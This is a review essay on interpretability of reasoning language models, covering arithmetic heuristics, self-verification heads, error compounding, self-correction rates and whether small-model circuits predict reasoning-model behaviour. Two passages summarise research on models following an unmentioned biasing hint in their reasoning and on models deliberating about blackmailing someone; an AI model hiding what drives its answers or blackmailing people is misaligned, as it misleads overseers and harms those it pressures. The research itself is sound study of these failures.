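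For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the model's behaviour, and 91% of these matched a rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. Accuracy didn't fall further because several rules support each answer. When the model got a problem wrong, the relevant neurons supported the right answer slightly less strongly on average, though there were no fewer of them than usual.

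Inside a written solution, "47 × 8 =" looks much like one of these prompts, so the same neurons probably help produce 376 there. Nikankin and colleagues did not test this, because none of their prompts contained written steps. Another 2024 study, which Pan and colleagues describe, provides some indirect support. It found neurons in Llama 2 that hold partial results, such as carries, during step-by-step arithmetic, though these may not be the neurons that answer bare prompts.

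The 8B Llama that DeepSeek-AI distilled from R1 would be a good model for testing directly whether the heuristics are still in use during written reasoning. Researchers could find its multiplication neurons with bare prompts, then switch them off while it writes a solution. If the model then wrote the wrong product for 47 × 8 but otherwise reasoned normally, and switching off other neurons had little effect, that would suggest it still uses the heuristics.

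The result might not hold for every model. Qwen models use one token per digit, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that such models may calculate differently. In a long solution, a model may also copy 376 from an earlier line instead of calculating it again.

### Checking a result and deciding whether to stop

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown puzzles with the method DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero. The model settled into a rigid format. To make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, it tried one expression after another, writing "(not 28)" after each failure, until it reached 40 × 14 ÷ 20, wrote "(this works)" and gave its answer. The result of each check therefore also determines whether the model tries another expression or answers.

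The target number is in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues looked for attention heads that attend to it when the model has just found a solution. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 put at least a tenth of their attention on the target number. Lee and colleagues also found feed-forward neurons in later layers that promote words such as "success" or "failed", and they ranked the 33 heads by how strongly the heads' weights would activate the "success" neurons.

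Switching off three heads, all in layer 17, was enough to disable the check. The model then rejected nearly every correct solution and kept searching. Switching off the "success" neurons themselves had a weaker effect, so the heads must also influence the verdict by other routes. Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole circuit, because other ways of ranking the heads led to different small groups that also disabled the check.

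The mechanism seems to predate reinforcement learning. When Lee and colleagues gave the base model five worked examples in the same format, switching off the 33 heads disrupted its checks almost every time, while switching off only the three had less effect. They suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. The backtracking signal that distillation put to new use was also already present in the base model, which is further evidence that training does not entirely replace the base model's mechanisms.

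The results were less clear for the 14B model distilled from R1. With 351 of its 1,920 heads switched off, it usually rejected a correct solution at first, then wrote "wait" and accepted it. Lee and colleagues take this as a hint of a larger circuit. But they switched heads off only when the model was about to give a verdict, so the heads were probably working again when it corrected itself. If so, writing more text simply let the model run the same check again.

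Checking is easy in Countdown because the model only has to compare its result with a number in the prompt. For a calculation such as 47 × 8 = 376, the prompt contains no answer to compare with the result. The study also provides little evidence about how the model chooses which expression to try next.

### Errors that a pass notices too late

Models can miss very simple mistakes when they have no target to compare against. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters whether short solutions to word problems were valid. Some solutions contained an arithmetic error that the final answer did not repeat, such as "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples." On these, the weakest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was right about 60% of the time, and a version of it trained for mathematics was right 99% of the time. Other solutions repeated the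 error in the final answer, such as "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples." Qwen2.5-1.5B was right on only 12% of these, and the other models also had great difficulty.

All four models could do the sums perfectly. But to check a solution, they relied on what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, which compare the digits of the two written numbers. These heads are in the lower and middle layers, while a probe could read the correct sum only from higher layers. For example, if the correct sum is 13 but the solution gives 16 both times, the heads compare 16 with 16 and detect no mismatch before the pass has computed 13.

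Bertolazzi and colleagues then copied the internal vector from layer 22 at the first digit of the sum into layer 1 at the second digit. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on repeated mistakes by about 81 percentage points. The model already had the information it needed, but in too late a layer for the comparison to use.

Writing the sum out could have a similar effect, as with the two-step recall questions. If a model writes "check: 5 + 8 = 13", the consistency heads can compare 13 with 16 in later passes. This may partly explain why reasoning models benefit from redoing a calculation in the text. Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't test written checks, however. They also had models judge solutions supplied to them, which may differ from a model checking its own reasoning.

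In the multiplication example, 47 × 8 = 386 followed by 2820 + 386 = 3206 contains no mismatch for such heads to detect. Calculating the product another way, such as 50 × 68 − 3 × 68 = 3400 − 204 = 3196, would create a mismatch with 3206.

### Small error rates over long solutions

Suppose a solution has n steps that all have to be right, each step goes wrong with probability e, and errors are independent. If a check finds and repairs a share c of the errors and never changes a correct step, then

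chance of a correct solution = (1 − e × (1 − c))ⁿ

If a model writes 100 steps that are each 99% reliable and nothing checks them, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A check that repairs 90% of errors cuts the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%, which raises that chance to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%.

| Errors left per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
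| 0.1% (or 1% with 90% repaired) | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% (or 0.1% with 90% repaired) | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Small improvements within single passes therefore matter more as solutions get longer. The difference between 99% and 99.9% accuracy is hard to notice on a single small sum, but over 100 steps it changes final accuracy by 54 points. This complicates comparisons between direct and written answers. Reinforcement learning could make each pass slightly better at products like 47 × 8, which would greatly increase accuracy on long solutions but barely change direct-answer scores on small products. The gain would then look as though it came from the writing alone. Researchers would have to test a very large number of small steps to detect the improvement within single passes.

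A check can also introduce errors. If it repairs 90% of errors but spoils 0.5% of correct steps, the error rate per step is about 0.6%, and only 55% of 100-step solutions succeed. In an extreme case, the Countdown model with three heads switched off rejected nearly every correct answer.

The assumption that errors are independent probably fails in several ways. One is that errors may cluster in certain problems. Suppose a model never makes a mistake on 90% of problems but gets each step wrong 10% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but about 90% of its 100-step solutions are correct, compared with 37% if the errors were spread evenly. So we can't infer the success rate of long solutions from average step accuracy alone.

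Clustering also makes checks less effective. If the heuristics for 47 × 8 favour 386, the model will probably get 386 again when it repeats the calculation, so a check that uses the same neurons will repair far fewer than 90% of such errors. A different method helps because it depends on different small sums.

The formula also assumes that every step is necessary. Long reasoning often continues after the answer has stopped changing, and a mistake at that stage may do no harm. Models can also return to an error many steps later, so the chance of repair depends on more than a single check right after each step.

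### Recovery after mistakes

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, measured how often models recover from mistakes. They compared thinking models, which were trained in long reasoning, with ordinary instruction-tuned models. They tested 15 open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks, three of which include images, and had GPT-4o label the behaviours and failures in 15,282 responses. Their recovery rate is the share of responses with at least one failure that still end in the correct answer.

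| Benchmark | Thinking models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| VisualPuzzles (visual reasoning) | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU (knowledge with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

On the first three, thinking models recover more than twice as often as instruction-tuned models. On MMLU-Pro, they make more logical errors but still do better overall. On MathVista and MMMU, recovery rates are about equal, and the thinking models do better because they make fewer logical errors. When GPT-4o found no failure, both kinds of model were right 96% to 99% of the time.

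The pattern reverses on LogiQA2, where the instruction-tuned models also have higher overall accuracy, 58.4% compared with 54.1%. They take more shortcuts, which often lead to the right answer. Part of the difference in recovery comes from the definition, because Nyandwi and colleagues count a shortcut as a failure even when the answer is right. They also count lucky guesses as failures, although these are correct by definition, so some apparent recoveries involve no repair.

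Self-correction is much more common in thinking models. Among responses with a failure, those with self-correction are right 39 points more often than those without it. The difference is only 12 points over all text-only responses, since self-correction is useful mainly when something has gone wrong. Models also express uncertainty more often after reasoning training, but text-only responses that express it are right 14 points less often than other responses.

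These are associations, and GPT-4o had the correct answer when it labelled the responses, which may have influenced its labels. Nyandwi and colleagues controlled for difficulty by having Qwen3-4B models solve the same mathematics problems eight times each. Solutions with self-correction were 27 points more accurate for the thinking version and 8 points more accurate for the instruction-tuned version. The advantage may shrink in larger models, since on MathVista it fell from 30 points in a 2B model to 6 in a 32B model.

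Models can learn to correct themselves without reinforcement learning. Nyandwi and colleagues examined two versions of OLMo-3-7B that had been through imitation training but not the later stages. The version trained on long reasoning corrected itself in 34.5% of responses, and the other did so in 1%. The researchers labeled only the text, so we can't tell from their results whether a written correction depends on heads like those Lee and colleagues found.

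### What a pass holds that the text does not state

The written reasoning leaves out much of what a forward pass computes. Lee and colleagues applied the logit lens just before their Countdown model wrote "this works" and found words such as "yes" and "bingo" in the last few layers. The model's fixed output format does not include these words, but the pass already contained the judgment that the attempt worked.

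In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. Their Jacobian lens measures an internal activation's average effect on the model's eventual outputs across many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026).

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compare the resulting set of representations to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain. The proposed workspace is a limited store of information available for report and deliberate reasoning, and most other processing stays outside it. A commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), places these representations in a band of intermediate layers.

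While a model writes 2820, a pass may already represent that 47 × 8 comes next, or that something has gone wrong, before either appears in the text. A pass also uses information that the model may never be able to put into words, such as the rule by which one neuron promotes results between 150 and 180 and so helps to produce 158. Even a complete list of the concepts a model could express might therefore leave out how it did the arithmetic.

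A forward pass may also hold an early answer to the whole problem. Pan and colleagues describe the Llama 2 study of categories as showing that the model worked toward an answer both directly from the question and through the written steps, and that the two routes came together in later layers. If a reasoning model does the same with 47 × 68, it may have an estimate of the product, 3196, before it has written either partial product. A written step would then add to the direct route without replacing it.

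The Jacobian lens might help to show whether reasoning training moves computation from the forward pass into the text or adds written steps to what the model still computes silently. Researchers could apply the lens to a model before and after reasoning training, as it writes a partial product, and check whether results that it once computed silently still appear. The test would work only for results that the model can put into words, and a carry of 7 may not be one of them. A lens that averages over many contexts might also miss a representation that matters only in multiplication.

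## What small models' single-pass circuits tell us about reasoning models

Anyone who uses circuits traced in small models to predict what a reasoning model will do is making an argument like this:

1. A circuit explains how a small model behaves on some task.
2. A stronger model contains the same circuit.
3. The stronger model relies on that circuit when it does the task.
4. So the stronger model will behave as the small one does.

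A small model's circuit can help explain a stronger model's answers only if the stronger model relies on that circuit too. If a model that answers directly has only one circuit for multiplying, that circuit will shape its answer. But a model that reasons in writing can have the circuit without relying on it. It could contain every neuron that makes a small model answer 3176 to 47 × 68 and still write the correct answer, 3196, because it never tries to multiply the two numbers in one pass.

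### One function, several mechanisms

Two models may not share a circuit even if they give the same answers. Philosophers call a function multiply realizable if different mechanisms can carry it out, as a pendulum or a quartz crystal can keep a clock on time. Two models can likewise both answer 376 to "47 × 8 =" using very different circuits. This matters for prediction because mechanisms that produce the same right answers can make different mistakes. A model that multiplied column by column and dropped the carry would answer 326, while one that relied on a bag of heuristics would be more likely to miss by a little, with 386 for example.

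Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes that for two models to have the same circuit, at minimum, some components in each must do the same job. The match is closer if those components also form at a similar point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect similarly to other components, or occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights.

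Trott tried two of these comparisons on very simple attention heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. His models had between 14 and 410 million parameters, with nine training runs for each size. The heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, but the layer they appeared in varied, even between runs that differed only in their random starting point. Trott measured where these heads attend but not what they contribute to the output, so the study doesn't establish that they all have the same function.

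Even a single model may use different circuits for different versions of one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divides four tasks into 32 variants and traces a circuit for each. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another. The clearest cases, where neither variant's circuit could explain the model's behaviour on the other, all came from two language tasks, not arithmetic. This is weak evidence that a model might also use its circuit for "47 × 8 =" inside a written solution, though the paper covers only five variants of arithmetic.

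*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that comparing individual circuits is ill-defined, citing a finding that one circuit can fit several interpretations and one interpretation can fit several circuits. It compares whole families of circuits instead. Predicting a model's mistakes only requires that the two circuits go wrong on the same inputs.

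### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists have the same problem when they test a substance on rats to learn what it does to people. To trust the extrapolation, they need to know that rats and people are alike in the relevant ways, but if they could find that out by studying the causal process in people, they would no longer need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), which Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews with language models in mind. Similarly, showing that a reasoning model relies on a small model's circuit seems to require tracing the circuit in the reasoning model, which would make studying the small model unnecessary.

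Steel's solution is comparative process tracing, which compares the two processes only at stages where a difference is likely to matter, preferably late ones, since earlier differences will tend to show up there. His example is aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds, which cause cancer in rats but had not been found to do so in mice. A trial on people would have been unethical, so researchers compared how the three species break the poisons down. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified the poisons very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Researchers could therefore treat rats as the better guide to humans without tracing the whole path from food to tumour.

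The circle is less of a problem for language models than for people, because researchers can intervene on an open model as they please. The main obstacle is the work involved. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes circuit tracing as labour-intensive and limited to individual examples. The circle remains a problem for closed models and for future models.

Comparative process tracing suggests an easy check for closed models whose developers release the full reasoning text. If heuristics tend to produce 386 and a dropped carry produces 326, the two mechanisms would differ at a late stage, in the wrong intermediate products written in that text. The check isn't conclusive, since a third mechanism could also produce near misses.

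Steel also discusses interventions that change the structure of the system they act on. An irrigation project let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one, which at first helped both poor and rich villagers. But the first crop had to be harvested quickly, so landowners began renting combine harvesters instead of hiring labourers, and the old ties between the two groups weakened. An accurate account of the village before the project would have been an unreliable guide to it afterwards.

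Reasoning training may be an intervention of this kind. A base model that has to answer 47 × 68 at once must handle the carries internally. Once it can write out the partial products, 2820 and 376, it may not need to, and an accurate description of the circuits it used to answer directly could stop being an account of how it multiplies. Distillation seems to change a model's mechanisms more than reinforcement learning does, so this risk is probably greater for distilled models.

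### What carries over, and how to check

Predictions from small models' circuits about how a model computes one step have the best chance of carrying over to reasoning models, since "47 × 8 =" inside a written solution looks much like a bare prompt. They hold if training has left the circuit intact and the surrounding text doesn't offer an easier way to get 376.

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) traces which internal states a model's answer depends on when it compares or sorts items. Models trained without written steps showed a clear pattern, but models trained with them showed none. This may only mean that the answer now depends on the written steps, but it shows that a pattern found in models that answer directly can be useless for explaining a model that writes out its steps.

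*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to check whether a circuit found on a bare prompt is also used inside a trace, the full text a model writes while reasoning. It finds the tokens of a written deduction that the model is uncertain about, then intervenes on the model's components to see which of them matter. For multiplication, we could take a trace that reaches "47 × 8 =" and copy in activations from an otherwise identical trace that reaches "47 × 9 =", but only for the components we identified using the bare prompt. If the model then writes 423 instead of 376, the same circuit is at work in both settings.

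A limit on single-pass computation that follows from the architecture applies to any standard transformer of similar depth, including a reasoning model between one written token and the next. It doesn't apply to designs that pass internal vectors from step to step. A limit that comes from a small model's size or training may disappear in a larger one, as the success of large models on two-step recall shows. Even a firm limit on single passes determines only how finely a reasoning model has to write out its steps, not which problems it can solve.

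We could measure that limit inside a trace by having a model play the shell game and write down the ball's position only after every second swap, then every third, and so on. If accuracy drops sharply when the number of swaps between written positions reaches about the number the model can follow in a direct answer, the single-pass limit also applies inside a trace. The model would first need some practice at skipping steps, because a model that has always written every step may fail just because it isn't used to skipping them.

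Small models that multiply directly tend to give answers that are slightly off. A reasoning model that uses the same circuit should make the same kind of error in its intermediate products, but the error reaches the final answer only if the answer depends on that product and the model doesn't correct it. Written solutions can also contain errors that we couldn't predict from any multiplication circuit, such as leaving out 47 × 8 when computing 47 × 68 and answering 2820.

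We could check this by collecting wrong intermediate products from many traces and asking the same model for those products directly. Similar errors in both places would support the prediction. Models rarely get 47 × 8 wrong, so the test would need harder steps, such as 4,738 × 7. It should also record what share of the errors the model later corrects, since the more it corrects, the less we can infer about its final answers from the circuit.

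A single-pass circuit tells us least about which strategy a reasoning model chooses. A reasoning model can split 47 × 68 into 47 × 60 and 47 × 8, or work out 50 × 68 and subtract 3 × 68. A small model that must answer at once never writes down a plan, so its multiplication circuit can't show how a larger model would choose between these methods. A signal that influences the choice may carry over, like the one Ward and colleagues found in a base model before places where a reasoning model backtracks. But the base model didn't act on that signal, so knowing about it would not have been enough to predict what the reasoning model does.

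We could test this by sampling many continuations from just before the sentence that announces a plan and counting how often each strategy appears. We could then switch off the suspected component during that sentence and count again. *Global CoT analysis*, an exploratory online post, describes a way to do the counting by grouping hundreds of traces for one prompt by strategy. For example, it would group solutions to a quadratic equation by whether they factor it, complete the square or use the formula.

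### "It multiplies by heuristics, so its successors will fail on long products"

Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B multiplies with a bag of heuristics, but they used prompts in which each number was a single token. A long product takes several tokens to write, so the circuit they traced doesn't show that Llama itself will fail on long products, let alone that later models will. It is reasonable to guess that heuristics would handle them badly, since the accuracy of small models falls as the number of carries rises.

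The prediction also assumes that successors share the mechanism, or at least its weaknesses. When Baherwani and colleagues put ten examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of four-digit products right without writing any steps, at a length where small models fail. It may have more and better heuristics, or it may do something else.

The successor can work through a multiplication in writing, and the larger mistake is to assume that it will try to produce the whole product in one pass. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers on paper takes 400 single-digit products and roughly as many additions. If each of these 800 steps goes wrong 0.1% of the time and nothing checks them, the model gets the product right 45% of the time. If checks repair nine errors out of ten, it succeeds 92% of the time. For 50-digit numbers, which take about 5,000 steps, it succeeds 0.7% of the time without checks and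 61% with them.

The successor does eventually fail, but at a length that depends on its error rate per step and how well it checks its work. The heuristics affect the error rate, but we can infer little from them about the checking. At such lengths, multiplication may not be the weakest part. At every step the model has to find the right digit among thousands in its own text. If its retrieval heads fail at this first, the model will fail as predicted, but for a reason unrelated to the heuristics.

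A narrower prediction is much more likely to hold. If a successor model still uses heuristics and has to answer directly, it should get less accurate as the numbers get longer, and its wrong answers should tend to be close to correct. When it writes out its work, its errors on a step should resemble those it makes when answering that step directly. Neither prediction implies that the model will get the whole product wrong.

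### The case for sentences and whole traces

Some interpretability researchers think the forward pass is the wrong place to start. Bogdan and colleagues call the usual focus on single passes "too fine-grained" for models that read their own output, and they propose the sentence as the unit of analysis. A conference presentation of *Thought Branches*, a paper by an overlapping group, sums up the position as "CoT is to a reasoning model as activations are to a forward pass". The paper adds that a reasoning model samples one of many possible paths, so even a complete account of one trace leaves out what the model would have done on another attempt.

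*Global CoT analysis* moves up another level by analysing hundreds of traces at once. It compares these levels of analysis to those in the sciences, where nobody expects to explain urbanisation by recording one person's brainwaves.

The base-16 problem shows why this is persuasive. We could have a correct circuit diagram for each of the thousands of forward passes in that solution and still not know that the sentence about converting to decimal was decisive. To find that out, we have to compare the answers the model reaches with and without that sentence.

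Coarse units may also be easier to reproduce. Venhoff and colleagues retrained one of their sparse autoencoders five times from different random starting points. On average, 93% of the sentence types matched between runs, compared with about 30% of the features in the much larger autoencoders that other researchers tested.

But sentence-level methods don't yet give consistent results about which sentence depends on which. Bogdan and colleagues measured this dependence both by resampling and by blocking all attention to a sentence, and the two sets of scores had an average correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compares attention-blocking scores with the logical links that the text suggests in QwQ-32B's solutions to AIME problems. The scores predicted those links no better than assuming that each step depends on the few steps just before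 it. The apparent logic of a trace is therefore an unreliable guide to what the model used.

Predicting a trace's outcome is also hard. *Global CoT analysis* condensed 1,000 traces per prompt into a graph and used it to estimate how often a half-finished trace would lead to the right answer. The graph did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro given 20 sample traces. Several simpler methods did worse than guessing 50% every time.

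### The case for the forward pass

One objection is that every token a model writes comes out of a forward pass, and the text does no computing of its own. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) come closest to making this argument in *State over Tokens*. They imagine someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word between losses. Visitors would see the results on the board but not the calculations that led from one word to the next, and might misread private abbreviations.

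They make the same point with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from the earlier ones, but the list doesn't show how. One program could compute two numbers at a time and write only the second, leaving 1, 5, 42. Another could add 10 to each number before writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back, leaving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Both programs would find 42 equally well, but anyone who took their output at face value would be wrong about how they computed it. Different computations can leave the same text, so multiple realizability also applies to a trace and the passes that produced it.

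Levy and colleagues call for methods that follow what the text does for the model over many passes, rather than a return to studying one pass at a time. They still think any explanation of a trace has to include the passes in which the model writes and reads it.

An experiment in *Thought Branches* shows that someone reading a model's reasoning can miss what influenced it. The 14B model distilled from R1 answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint favouring a wrong option, such as a professor's opinion. The experimenters chose solutions that followed the hint without mentioning it, then pasted longer and longer portions of them after the same questions with the hint removed. As the pasted text grew, the model became steadily more likely to choose the hinted option, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The word "wait" also appeared 30% less often in solutions written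 with a hint. The hint had evidently biased many small choices in the reasoning. Resampling the text revealed this bias, but explaining how the hint affects each choice would require looking inside the forward passes.

Forward passes produce everything a reasoning model writes, but they aren't the best basis for every prediction. We should look at them to find out why a model got a partial product wrong. But if we want to predict which of two ways a model will split up 47 × 68, it's usually more useful to measure how often it chooses each one over many traces. A circuit is then useful mainly for explaining those frequencies.

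Bogdan and colleagues connect the written reasoning to attention heads inside the model. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, mostly sentences of planning, doubt or checking. Different receiver heads tend to attend to the same sentences. Their attention is more narrowly concentrated in the distilled model than in its base model, and switching them off reduces accuracy more than switching off random heads. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) likewise tries to match short operations in the text to patterns in a model's internal representations.

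### Moving reasoning text from one model to another

If a reasoning model computes much of its answer in its written reasoning, a different model given that reasoning should tend to reach the same answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested this with five reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used another language model to remove any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning, then replaced each model's reasoning with another model's and had it answer. On 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, which asks for clinical values calculated from a patient's notes, sharing reasoning raised how often the models agreed from 25% to as much as 66%.

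Agreement included shared wrong answers, and the effect on accuracy depended on who had written the reasoning:

| Reasoning supplied | Nemotron 1.5B | GPT-OSS 20B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 45% | 36% |
| The model's own | 14% | 43% | 38% |
| Nemotron 1.5B's | 14% | 24% | 30% |
| QwQ-32B's | 34% | 39% | 38% |

The smallest model does nearly as well as the other two when it is given QwQ's reasoning, and GPT-OSS loses about half its accuracy when it is given the smallest model's. These models presumably differ a good deal internally, yet their answers become more alike when they work from the same text. For such questions, knowing what the text contains seems more useful than knowing which circuits will process it.

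These results are limited because a text that sets out every value and stops just before the last sum leaves the reader almost nothing to compute, even with the answer removed. At least three of the five models also derive from Qwen, so their circuits may have more in common than those of unrelated models. And the experiment tests how models finish from a complete text, which is little evidence of whether they would have written similar texts themselves. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, study an intermediate case, where a weaker model continues from part of a stronger model's solution to a competition problem. They warn that a model's chance of success often doesn't rise steadily as its reasoning grows, and that some of the sharpest improvements come at steps that are hard to interpret.

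Single sentences transfer between models much less well than complete texts. *Thought Branches* took models' reasoning about whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing and inserted sentences meant to discourage these actions. Sentences from other models hardly changed the final decision. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself produced when resampled at that point had much larger effects. The other models' sentences did often change the plan briefly, in 64% of the blackmail cases compared with 67% for the resampled ones. Perhaps the models took them up and later returned to their earlier course, which they can't do when another model has written the whole text.

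### What lasts through further training

Patterns in reasoning text can hold across models whose circuits nobody has compared. Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, grouped the common sentence openings in 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models and found the same seven moves in all 12 models, including drawing a conclusion, trying out a hypothesis and backtracking. Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, suggests that extrapolation may sometimes be possible without tracing a process. This could be such a case, since we could predict with some confidence that the next reasoning model will also backtrack.

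It is harder to predict how often or to what effect. Lee, Queen and Zou's classifier used the moves and typical phrases in a trace to identify which model had written it, and was right 80% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. When it was wrong, it tended to confuse models with similar training. It attributed 41% of the traces from a 70B Llama distilled from R1 to a 32B Qwen also distilled from R1, although the base models come from different developers. But it attributed only 10% of Kimi K2.5's traces to its predecessor, K2. So the style of reasoning seems to depend more on the text a model learned from than on its base model, and it can change noticeably from one version to the next.

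The same pattern can also mean different things depending on how hard the problem is. On easy problems, correct traces contained many more confident moves than tentative ones, and this gap predicted success fairly well, but it did not predict success on hard problems.

Further reinforcement learning can change a model's written reasoning a great deal. In one of Yu and colleagues' models, the reasoning shrank to a placeholder phrase. Pal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a small model raised agreement among five other models that read its reasoning from 11% to 39%, but did not make them more accurate. For a second small model, both agreement and accuracy rose.

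Circuits for single steps look more durable, at least under reinforcement learning. Most weights barely change, and the heads the Countdown model used to check its results were already active in its base model. But the evidence on text and the evidence on circuits come from different models, and a circuit can survive training even if the model no longer uses it. A direct comparison would save checkpoints during one reinforcement-learning run and, at each checkpoint, count the moves in the model's text and repeat the swap of 47 × 8 for 47 × 9. A run in which the written reasoning becomes empty would be especially informative, because the swap could show whether the multiplication circuit still works in a model that no longer writes the products down.
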